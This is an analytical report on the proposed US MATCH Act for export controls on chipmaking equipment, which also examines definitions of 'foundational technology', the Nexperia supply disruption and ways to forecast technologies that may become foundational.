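The Senate bill lets officials remove some older equipment that fails the test, but not immersion machines. It also fixes the comparison at the date the law takes effect, so later Chinese progress would not count. The House texts have no such date, require an annual review and expire after five years, so they can adapt better to changes in the industry.

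### Which product to compare

Changing the comparator from the market leader to American and allied suppliers could move items on or off the list. The table below shows three hypothetical tools, with capability measured in wafers an hour. In this example, Chinese companies make all three in high volume, and "comparable" means at least 90 per cent of the other product's speed.

| Tool | Market leader | Another US or allied maker | Best Chinese maker | April House text | June House text |
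|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching tool | Allied company, 200 | 120 | 130 | Listed | Depends on which product officials choose |
| Cleaning tool | Chinese company, 130 | 200 | 130 | Not listed | Listed |
| Coating tool | Allied company, 130 | 200 | 130 | Not listed | Depends on which product officials choose |

The cleaning tool example shows a weakness in the April wording. A Chinese company could lead the market by selling many cheap machines, and officials would then be comparing China with itself, leaving a much better American tool unprotected. The June wording fixes this, but it refers to "the product" of a group of countries whose companies may sell several. The list will be longer if officials compare the Chinese tool with the best of these products than if they choose the weakest.

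The Senate bill defines the market leader as the company with the largest share of the global market for tools with the same function. That company is easy to identify from sales data, but officials would first have to decide which tools have the same function. Etching as a whole, for example, has a different leader and a different Chinese challenger from cryogenic etching, which the bill names.

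### High volume and comparable quality

The Senate's 75 per cent threshold depends on demand, which controls can change. Suppose Chinese factories want 80 machines a year and Chinese makers can build 65 good ones. The threshold is 60 machines (75 per cent of 80), so the machine is off the list. If the factories expect a ban and stockpile, raising their orders to 120, the threshold rises to 90 and the machine goes back on the list, partly because buyers feared a control.

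Without a numerical threshold for high volume, officials could reasonably use different standards for different items. Making 65 units a year might be high volume for lithography machines, but it would be tiny for a part that factories replace regularly.

"Comparable" is harder to define. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool is comparable if an advanced chipmaker based outside the countries of concern would consider it at least as good a choice for mass production as the market leader's, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. Some Chinese etching tools may come close. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, the Chinese company Advanced Micro-fabrication Equipment (AMEC) makes some etching tools for 5-nanometre production and has sent tools to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. Sending tools to these customers does not prove that the tools are equally good, but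 it is relevant evidence.

The Senate's test is based on an imaginary buyer with a free choice, but real Chinese buyers cannot get the leader's tool at all. Suppose a Chinese lithography machine costs the same as ASML's but processes only 60 per cent as many wafers. A factory would need about 1.67 times as many machines for the same output. If lithography normally accounts for a quarter of its equipment spending, that spending would rise by about 17 per cent. No chipmaker with a free choice would buy the Chinese machine, so it would fail the Senate's test. But a Chinese factory with state support could pay the extra and keep producing.

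The bill's test therefore finds tools that China is behind in making, but losing access to them would not always stop China from making advanced chips. An office could correct for this, and get a better estimate of f, by also estimating for each listed item how many advanced chips Chinese factories could make with the best tool they can get.

### Chucks, light sources and other parts

Both House texts name some components that officials must consider: electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, certain radio-frequency power generators, impedance matching networks, optics and lasers. An electrostatic chuck uses electric charge to hold a wafer flat while a machine works on it. In many etching and deposition tools, a radio-frequency generator powers the electrically charged gas used to etch or deposit material, and a matching network makes sure the power reaches the gas instead of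 reflecting back. The light sources, lasers and optics are parts of lithography and inspection machines.

If Congress names a part, officials can still leave it off the list, but they must explain their method to Congress and certify that the government has no information indicating that the part qualifies. That is hard to prove, so a cautious agency would probably include most of the named parts. Congress has in effect ranked these parts above hundreds of others, which officials can omit without such an explanation.

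Parts are worth examining because some, such as chucks, wear out, so an interruption in supply soon affects machines already in use. Parts also give the United States power over foreign products. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes deep-ultraviolet light sources in California. If the Netherlands kept allowing exports of the finished machines to China, Washington could restrict the use of American light sources in those machines. Both chambers' texts mention this method.

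The bill would also stop Chinese equipment makers from buying most foreign parts that US law can reach. The House texts do this by classifying any factory of a Chinese chipmaking-equipment company as a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility", whatever it produces.

Export controls are harder to enforce on small, standard parts than on bus-sized machines. Customs officers would have to tell a controlled power generator from a similar one meant for another industry, and a distributor could ship the controlled one through several countries. In the formula, parts may have a lower f than some machines because China cannot make them well, but they may also have a lower e.

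### Immersion lithography machines

Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the most disputed item the bill would cover. In these machines, light passes through a lens and then a thin layer of water on its way to the wafer. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly:

Feature size = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and has a practical minimum of about 0.27. A dry machine has an aperture of about 0.93, which gives features of 56 nanometres. Water lets the aperture reach 1.35, which shrinks the features to about 39 nanometres.

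Chipmakers can print finer features by splitting a dense pattern into two or more exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and the extra steps take time and ruin more chips. But a factory can make 7-nanometre chips this way without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Netherlands has kept from China since 2019. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) concludes that China's easy access to older lithography machines is a greater threat than its reported EUV prototype.

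ASML dominates the market for immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan is a distant second. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023 that it had built an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has tested a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. The prototype is also rated for 28 nanometres, and its makers hope to reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning.

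By late October 2026, leading Chinese chipmakers expected their first Chinese-made advanced chipmaking machine before the end of the year. But according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026), these machines are not yet ready for production. A first delivery usually begins a long period of testing, because a machine that prints one good wafer may still break down too often or drift out of alignment.

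Immersion machines therefore clearly meet the bill's test in late 2026. China does not make them in high volume under any reasonable reading, and a Chinese machine still awaiting production use is not comparable with ASML's. Even if officials compared it with the weakest allied product, that product would be a Nikon machine already sold for mass production. The choice of allied product matters much less here than it does for etching tools.

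The Senate bill names immersion machines, so they would be on its list anyway. The House texts refer to control-list entries, including one for lithography equipment. They disregard one of that entry's technical limits, apparently to cover the less precise immersion machines too.

Enforcement should also be easier than for most items, because only two foreign companies sell the machines and the buyer needs the manufacturer's specialists to install them. The current rules are weaker because some of them depend on who the buyer is and what it plans to make. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, proposes regulating the machines by what they can produce instead of what buyers declare. It also proposes that governments normally refuse exports to the whole of China.

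The MATCH Act takes the same countrywide approach but exempts existing factories that foreign companies own and operate. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools*, a group of lawmakers made a similar case in a letter to the Secretaries of State and Commerce, arguing that lists of named companies leave gaps that are difficult to close once a machine has crossed the border.

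### Servicing the machines China already has

A ban on new sales would not affect the machines already in Chinese factories. According to Chiu, China uses 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. They need regular calibration, replacement parts and software updates, and the manufacturer provides much of this.

The value of servicing depends on how quickly the machines would deteriorate without it. Suppose each runs 90 per cent of the time with full support and 70 per cent without. Ending support would then reduce output as much as removing 76 of China's 343 machines. Chinese engineers would learn to do some of the work themselves, so the effect might be large at first and then fade. They could also take parts from some machines to keep others running.

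The bill defines servicing broadly, including remote help, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance. Under the Senate version, officials would normally deny licences for it. The House texts seem more lenient at first because they require only a licence, but a later clause requires officials to certify each year that they review applications for servicing at key facilities under the same presumption of denial as exports.

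Chiu argues that continued American and allied servicing speeds up China's work on its own immersion machines, and that existing US export rules already allow a response. A plausible reason for the speedup is that a factory with reliable imported machines can test a Chinese-made one on real wafers without stopping production. If Chiu is right about the existing rules, BIS could restrict servicing even if Congress dropped the MATCH Act.

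However, a servicing ban can have its full effect only once. The Dutch and American governments have some influence over China while they can still threaten to withdraw ASML's engineers. Once the engineers leave, Chinese factories have a strong reason to train replacements.

### Does a control create its own replacement?

Critics of export controls often argue that bans encourage a rival to develop substitutes. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to risk its production on worse domestic ones. A ban removes the better option, so Chinese toolmakers gain customers, revenue and a place to test their products. They then improve, and eventually the banned item no longer meets the condition that justified the control.

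In the earlier example, with B at $10 billion, e at 90 per cent and C at $3 billion, the control stops being worthwhile when China can meet about 67 per cent of its own needs. Starting from 20 per cent and gaining 5 percentage points a year, Chinese makers would take about nine years to get there. If the control doubled their pace, they would take less than five. The faster pace would also leave less to withhold in a later crisis, because after eight years Chinese makers could meet all of China's demand instead of 60 per cent.

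The strength of the argument depends on how much of the Chinese effort is a response to controls, and much of it began before them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the targets in the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. China was to make half its 90-nanometre lithography machines at home before 2020, immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Beijing would have funded this work even without Dutch export restrictions.

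But factory managers don't buy worse machines just because the government sets a target. According to Tom's Hardware, nearly half of ASML's equipment shipments in the second quarter of 2024 went to China. Some of those orders were probably stockpiling, but they also show that Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's machines while they could get them. Export controls probably affected these chipmakers more than they affected the state's plans.

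The evidence so far suggests that export controls have delayed China's progress in lithography. The target for immersion machines was 2025, but in October 2026 Chiu still considered them unready for production. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) also concludes that controls have slowed China's chip industry, but adds that older equipment is helping China narrow the gap in AI hardware. Both publications favour tighter controls, but the missed target doesn't depend on their judgement.

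A missed target is still weak evidence about the effect of controls, since lithography machines are extremely difficult to build and China might have been just as late without them. The evidence of faster progress is weak for a similar reason. AMEC's sales in the third quarter of 2023 were 41 per cent higher than a year earlier, just before the United States tightened its equipment controls in October 2022. But China was also building many new factories, so AMEC would have sold more tools anyway.

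By 2023 AMEC was making some tools for 5-nanometre production, while China's main lithography company was still hoping to unveil a 28-nanometre machine. The difficulty of making the tools seems to explain more of that gap than policy does. Controlling exports of a tool that Chinese companies can nearly match will mostly shift sales to them, but controlling one that takes 10 or 15 years to master can be useful for much of that time, even if it makes Chinese engineers work faster.

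The MATCH Act's sponsors would respond by cutting off Chinese equipment makers as well as chipmakers. The bill's opening statement says that such companies should not "utilize or benefit from" American or allied technology or components. If a shortage of good parts slowed Chinese progress in the example back to 5 points a year, the control would again last about nine years. But the same incentive would then apply to parts, and Chinese suppliers of chucks and power generators would gain a captive market. Whether this slows China for long depends on which of those parts are hard to make.

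### Objections from allies

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives economic risk to ASML as a second reason for the rejection. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally.

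China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's net sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). That is only about half of China's present share, which suggests the bank expects ASML to keep selling some machines there or find other buyers. The Japanese equipment makers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose sales too.

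Ricketts replies that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* had already urged the government to use incentives and leverage to fully align Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones. The bill's supporters also want a "level playing field", since American toolmakers lose sales when foreign competitors are allowed to sell to a factory that American firms are barred from supplying.

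On sovereignty, the sponsors can point out that their texts put diplomacy first. The Senate bill calls a negotiated agreement the "most sustainable path", and all three versions let officials lift the American controls on a country that adopts its own. The June text also requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the list. But an ally that refuses to adopt controls would still face the American ones after the deadline, so its only choice is which government imposes the ban.

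When Washington estimates the cost of a control to "home industry", it can easily overlook ASML's losses, because most of them fall on the Netherlands. A Dutch official using the same formula would give those losses far more weight and might reach the opposite conclusion. The Netherlands also has to help enforce the control. If Dutch reluctance reduced e in the example from 90 to 40 per cent, the yearly benefit would fall from $4.2 billion to $0.2 billion.

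This is a good reason to negotiate even if Congress cares only about American interests. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) also argues that the United States must rally its partners. Cooperation has continued during the dispute over the bill. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, in June, according to *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026).

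China, too, has denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could retaliate, as it did with gallium in December 2024, and an estimate of C should allow for that.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, also had doubts about the bill, calling it too broad and saying it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Later that day, the negotiators released a defence bill that included the measure. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, had arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop the measure, but the House was due to be preparing for a vote by then.

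## What foundational means in law, industry and economics

The MATCH Act would base its list on what China cannot make. The older Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" but defines neither term. In everyday use, a foundational technology is one that many others depend on. Lawyers, the chip industry and economists each use the term more narrowly and would pick out different items.

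### Section 1758

Section 1758 of the act, codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires officials from several departments to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that older control lists do not already cover. They must consider the technology's development in other countries, the effect export controls would have on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also invite public comment. The Commerce Department must then require a licence to export these technologies to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

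Section 1758 leaves out technologies on the older lists, so it applies mainly to items that exporters can ship to most places without a licence, including everything in the EAR99 class. The technologies that BIS names under the section therefore don't include all of the most important ones, many of which were already controlled before the law existed.

The word "foundational" came out of a compromise in Congress. Some members wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to also review certain overseas joint ventures. They thought foreign partners were using these ventures to acquire foundational industrial know-how. Industry and BIS both objected, according to a legal note on JD Supra, and Congress instead told BIS to identify the technologies. Lawmakers therefore seem to have had in mind established know-how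 that an American company might share with a partner, as well as new inventions.

### The 2020 request for criteria

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with emerging technologies in 2018 and turned to foundational ones in 2020. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), it asked the public eight questions, including how to define the term and whether it should cover "enabling technologies" such as tooling and test equipment. BIS mentioned chipmaking equipment and its software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples.

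BIS also proposed looking at what foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, since this might show where they depended on American technology. This is a sensible clue, but it would reveal least about the uncontrolled items that section 1758 is meant to find, because buyers have little reason to smuggle what they can buy legally.

Under the notice, a foundational technology might need stricter controls if one of its present or potential uses threatened national security. The number of other technologies that relied on it was not part of the test.

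The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) conceded that chips are foundational "under the common understanding of the term" but opposed designating them as a category. Under its proposed definition, BIS would have to find that a technology was essential to national security, that it was necessary for weapons, espionage or similar uses, and that no international agreement already controlled it. The technology would also have to be "unavailable in or otherwise not being developed in foreign countries".

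That last condition would leave the category almost empty, because the same submission describes foundational technologies as mature and probably widely available. It also says the United States has no monopoly in any segment of the chip supply chain.

Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, made the same point more directly. Its *Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* calls foundational technologies basic and "already generally widely available", and argues that BIS must therefore explain how a control could stop them from spreading. SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, concluded that most of its members' technology should fall outside the category.

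These groups had a lot of money at stake. American chip companies made more than 80 per cent of their sales abroad, and the Semiconductor Industry Association cited an estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost them nearly $83 billion a year. Their main objection, that much of this technology is available abroad, is still a good one. But some of it comes from very few sellers. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion lithography machines, and both are in allied countries, so a control imposed jointly with those countries could work even though one imposed by the United States alone would fail.

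### Why BIS stopped sorting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies in May 2022, in a proposed rule on four marine toxins. Its *Commerce Control List* (2022) explains that a technology can be foundational for a company that already uses it in production and emerging for a competitor still developing it. The toxins were also hard to classify, because they occur in nature and so are hardly emerging, but the methods for making and collecting them are new. BIS said that sorting technologies this way had sometimes delayed controls, and that the law did not require it to treat the two classes differently. It would now call every technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology".

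By then BIS was using "emerging" and "foundational" to describe stages in a technology's life. That fits "emerging" but is a poor reading of "foundational", which ordinarily means that other things rely on a technology, whatever its age. New chip-design software can be both emerging and foundational as soon as the first factory needs it. Officials could have spent years on borderline cases between the two categories without affecting any licence.

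Two of the factors in the law, foreign development and the likely effectiveness of controls, also tend to count against technologies that are foundational in the ordinary sense. The more products rely on a technology, the more companies around the world have a reason to make it. Widely used technologies are therefore often developed abroad, which makes controls on them less likely to be effective. The main exceptions are technologies that few companies make, such as lithography.

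The change had little practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* counts 38 emerging technologies that BIS had put on the control list by then, 24 of them ingredients for chemical weapons. BIS had not named any foundational technologies. Chipmaking equipment, which BIS had used as its leading example of a foundational technology in 2020, came under much tighter controls in October 2022, less than five months after BIS dropped the label.

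Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, feared that established technologies would now escape control. In the committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*, he recalled that Congress had given up CFIUS reviews of joint ventures in exchange for BIS's work on these technologies. With two lists, Congress could see that one was empty. A combined list can grow even if BIS adds only new technologies, so its length doesn't show whether officials have looked at the old ones.

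Later controls give McCaul some support. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* describes the next additions: two materials for new kinds of chip, software for designing chips with the newest transistor structure, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. All four look more emerging than foundational. Other governments had already agreed to control them in December 2021, so section 1758 mostly made the American rules take effect sooner. However, four items are too few to establish a pattern, and BIS was still using the section in June 2026, when it sent the White House a rule on "Critical Technologies Controls" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026).

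The word is still used in Congress, but with another meaning. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report (2024) uses "foundational technologies" for chip architecture, design software, machine tools and factories, because China cannot make advanced chips without them. This is close to the MATCH Act's idea of a chokepoint and almost the opposite of Business Roundtable's meaning, "widely available".

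### Older chips and general-purpose technologies

In the chip industry, "foundational chips" often means mature-node chips. *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (Chin, 2025) puts the usual boundary at 28 nanometres and above. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) calls the same products "mature node semiconductors" or "legacy chips". These chips include microcontrollers, sensors and power-management chips.

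The choice of name can influence the argument. "Legacy" suggests that a chip is on its way out, while "foundational" suggests that everything else depends on it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on Chinese chips, uses "foundational" in its paper and cites a Rhodium Group forecast that Chinese firms will make nearly 40 per cent of foundational chips within a decade. It also calls polysilicon a "foundational input", using the word in its everyday sense. In the industry, the term strictly refers only to the age of the manufacturing process, so a 90-nanometre chip for a singing greetings card qualifies even though nothing important depends on it.

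Economists have a related idea, the general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in the 1990s. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. A general-purpose technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes further inventions possible in the industries that use it. Those inventions in turn lead to improvements in the technology. When chips get cheaper and faster, phone makers and medical equipment makers find new uses for them, and the extra sales pay for research into better chips.

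The concept of a general-purpose technology is about long-term growth, so it captures a kind of harm that supply-chain studies miss. A country cut off from such a technology would lose some current output and also the inventions its companies would have made with it. But the concept suits broad technologies much better than single items, so a particular diode or machine does not easily qualify even though semiconductors as a whole do.

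The table applies the legal, industrial and economic meanings to the same items.

| Item | Section 1758 | "Foundational chip" | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography machine | Possibly, for models that older controls miss | No, it is a machine | No, only chip factories use it |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Little to add, as it has had its own control since December 2024 | No, it is an advanced product | No, nearly all of it goes into AI accelerators |
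| Cheap power-control chip | Eligible, but a weak candidate because many countries make it | Yes | Partly: wide use, but slow improvement and few new inventions |

Whether immersion machines legally count as foundational depends largely on which definition officials use. The House committee's definition includes them because China cannot yet make a production-ready one, while the Semiconductor Industry Association's excludes them because Dutch and Japanese companies make them all.

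HBM fits all of these definitions poorly, although it was the binding constraint on accelerators for much of 2025 and 2026. An economist could reasonably argue that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and that HBM matters as one of its inputs. But this argument relies on the importance of AI rather than of HBM itself, and none of these definitions has a rule for tracing importance from a technology back to its inputs.

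### Nexperia: cheap parts and stopped car factories

A 2025 dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia showed how much can depend on very simple parts. Nexperia makes more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and basic logic chips a year, according to the Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026). These parts sell for fractions of a penny each and are used in brakes, electric windows and airbags, but they don't do the calculations for training frontier AI models.

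Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, owns Nexperia. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia. At about the same time, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia under a rarely used law on the availability of goods, citing poor governance and the risk of losing technology. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts without a licence.

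The ban was effective because Nexperia finished most of its chips in China. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70 per cent of its finished products came from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility. A Chinese professor told Reuters that the Dutch "only took over an office building" (The Jerusalem Post).

Honda was among the companies hit hardest. In November 2025 it built 53,646 vehicles in North America, 61 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Over the previous ten months, output there had fallen by only 3 per cent. Its chief financial officer told investors that it would lose 110,000 vehicles in the region because of the chip shortage (WardsAuto). The company estimated the financial impact at 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025).

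Adnkronos' *Japan Automakers' Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025) makes the effect look even larger by attributing the whole 33.7 per cent drop in Honda's worldwide production in November to the shortage. But Honda's Asian output fell by 19 per cent that month after falling by 18 per cent over the previous ten months, so Nexperia probably had little to do with the Asian decline.

Nissan also cut production, and the German supplier Bosch shortened factory hours. Several other suppliers were days from stopping production lines when China let some exports resume in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. Toyota has told its suppliers to hold several months of chips since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, so it was better prepared.

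The usual measures would have shown little risk. Nexperia has about 9.7 per cent of the world market for discrete semiconductors, which adds only 94 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Hazarika noted on 23 October that Infineon, STMicroelectronics and others sold equivalent parts, and expected inventories to give carmakers time to switch. But a carmaker has to test a new part before using it, and the Martens Centre says replacing an approved supplier commonly takes 12 to 24 months.

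A market-wide estimate of months of supply lost can understate the loss for individual parts. If Nexperia supplies a tenth of the market, a replacement takes 12 months and buyers hold one month of stock, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 × 12 − 1, or 0.2 months of normal supply. For a car part with Nexperia as its only approved supplier, the share is 1 and the loss is 11 months. To identify such parts, an analyst would have needed to know which suppliers each customer had approved. Even Bosch, which buys about €200 million of Nexperia's products a year, did not have enough alternatives ready.

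### What the dispute says about rankings led by AI

A ranking based on frontier training would have put Nexperia's parts at or near the bottom. Such a ranking would be a fair guide to what limits AI, but a government would make a serious mistake if it used it to judge what its economy could not do without. Chin argues that governments had concentrated on advanced chips and assumed that older ones had little strategic weight. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, likewise contrasts the excitement over AI chips with the neglect of legacy ones. BIS had paid legacy chips some attention, though, publishing its survey of mature-node chips ten months before the dispute.

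The trouble arose because one company had most of its finishing capacity in China, its customers held small stocks, and two governments were fighting over who controlled the company. The same diode from a supplier with plants in several countries would have been a much smaller risk, so the case does not show that all mature-node chips deserve a high rank. A study of the chips alone would not have predicted the dispute, because it was about ownership.

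It also doesn't follow that governments should spend much on such parts. Suppose a car contains 300 Nexperia chips at half a cent each, for a total of $1.50. Honda expected to ship 3.34 million vehicles in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, so six months' supply would have cost about $2.5 million. Storing thousands of different parts at the right suppliers would cost more, perhaps many times more, but the total would still be small compared with a $1 billion loss. A government that spotted the weakness could have achieved most of the benefit by telling carmakers about it.

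The connection with AI has since become closer. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres (Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026)). Tilger has an interest in describing his products as scarce, but the head of STMicroelectronics, a rival, also reported "many bottlenecks". AI servers also need simple power chips. An office that ranks only the items AI needs will miss the carmakers and other customers that AI companies are outbidding.

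A ranking may soon need to list Nexperia as two suppliers. In February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation of the company and upheld the suspension of its Chinese chief executive (Corder and Chan, *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*, 2026). Meanwhile, its Chinese arm has been looking for other sources of wafers (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). In November the officials the court had put in charge began sounding out investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but they deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

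### Counting what depends on a technology

The everyday meaning of "foundational" is the most useful one for supply-chain analysis. An office can measure how foundational a technology is by counting the critical products that would fail without it, including those that rely on it only through another input.

The office first fixes a list of critical products. It then imagines that the technology has disappeared and marks everything that needs it and has no substitute ready within, say, a year. Next it marks everything that needs a marked item, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. The score is the number of critical products with a mark, or, if some matter more than others:

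Score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here f is 1 if a product fails and 0 if it survives, and w is its weight. With every weight set to 1, the formula is a simple count.

Suppose the list has eight products, including AI servers. Six, including the servers, contain chips that need immersion lithography. All eight need some kind of power-control chip, and only one company's version is approved for three of them, not including the servers. The last column gives AI servers a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1.

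| What disappears | Fail directly | Fail through another input | Simple count | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power-control chips | 8 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| Immersion lithography | 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| One company's power-control chip | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| HBM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Immersion lithography would score zero if the office counted only direct users, because lithography machines are used to make chips and are not built into products such as cars. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) ranks above the single company's chip if an AI server is weighted more heavily than three ordinary products. The power-control chip scores 8 if the office removes the whole type and 3 if it removes only one supplier's version. Both figures are useful, but the Nexperia dispute involved one supplier's version.

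The count deliberately leaves out who makes the technology and how likely its loss is. Nitrogen would score very high but still be a low priority because its supply is so secure. The office can judge supply risk and foreign availability afterwards. Separating these steps avoids a problem with the Semiconductor Industry Association's definition, under which a widely available technology could not be foundational.

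The office needs the time limit because supply chains contain loops. Chip factories need electricity, power grids need control chips, and chipmaking machines contain chips. Over a long enough period, the loss of almost any widely used input could spread to every product on the list. The office also has to settle that list before it starts counting, because listing ten car models separately would make every car part look more foundational.

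Technologies already in wide use score higher on this count, which leaves out the future inventions that interest economists. A new technology with few users scores low however promising it is, so an office has to estimate its prospects separately.

Much of the data would come from product teardowns. S&P Global Mobility reviewed teardowns of about 100 vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in every one. That gives an upper limit on how many of these vehicles depended on Nexperia, because some would have had a second approved supplier for each part. To find out which vehicles' production would have stopped without Nexperia's chips, an analyst would have to ask the manufacturers which substitutes they had already tested.

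## Estimating whether a technology will become foundational

An office can assess an established technology by counting the products that depend on it, but for a newer one it has to estimate whether products will ever depend on it. Under section 1758 of the 2018 US export-control law, as set out in the U.S. Code, an advisory committee has the similar task of naming emerging and foundational technologies that might arrive within the next five or ten years. Forecasts that could turn out wrong would be more useful, because almost any technology might arrive within ten years and the committee could name any of them without being wrong.

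### Writing a forecast that someone can check

Nobody can check a forecast unless it specifies a technology, a threshold, a date and a probability. For example, a forecast about co-packaged optics, a new way of connecting chips in AI data centres, depends heavily on its wording.

Accelerators in a training cluster constantly exchange results. The data mostly travel over copper within a rack of servers and as light through glass fibre between racks. A pluggable module on the front of a network switch, the machine that directs traffic between servers, usually converts the electrical signal to light. The signal has to cross a circuit board to reach the module, and Nvidia puts the loss on the way at 22 decibels, so less than 1 per cent of the signal's power arrives. Co-packaged optics puts the converter, called an optical engine, in the same package as the switch chip. This cuts the loss to about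 4 decibels, so about 40 per cent of the power arrives and the equipment needs much less electricity to restore the signal.

The claim that co-packaged optics will become foundational to AI is too vague to check, so the office replaces it with a more specific one, such as "At least half of the training compute that frontier developers install in 2030 will be in clusters where co-packaged optics carries most of the data between racks." It then assigns that claim a probability.

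The question's wording has to exclude similar designs. In near-packaged optics, the engine sits on the circuit board beside the chip's package, where a technician can replace it. TrendForce's *Optical Interconnects Become Critical to AI Factory Expansion* (2026) forecasts that combined sales of near-packaged and co-packaged optics will grow from about $100 million in 2025 to more than $39 billion in 2030, so that figure could not settle a question about co-packaged optics alone. Sales of a particular switch chip could not settle it either, because Nvidia sells its Spectrum-6 for use with both pluggable and co-packaged optics. The office should also name its data source in advance, since cluster operators rarely publish how their clusters are wired.

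A technology can be widely used without users depending on it. If operators could return to pluggable modules within a few months, for example, losing co-packaged optics would do little harm. The office therefore also needs to estimate the probability that, if the technology reaches the threshold, users could not replace it within a year. Multiplying this by the probability of reaching the threshold gives the probability that the technology becomes foundational.

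### The National Network's pilot on future transistors

Some candidates are much further from the market than co-packaged optics. Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, and researchers are working on at least a dozen possible successors. A US research group studied these successors in a one-year, $4 million pilot that involved 13 universities and produced five demonstrations, according to the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future*.

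*Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment* (Morgan, 2023) describes structured interviews for the chip demonstration. By June 2023 the team had completed seven and planned up to ten. Each expert chose the two or three technologies they knew best from a list of a dozen, placed each in a stage of development, and answered detailed questions about its likely performance, cost and uses.

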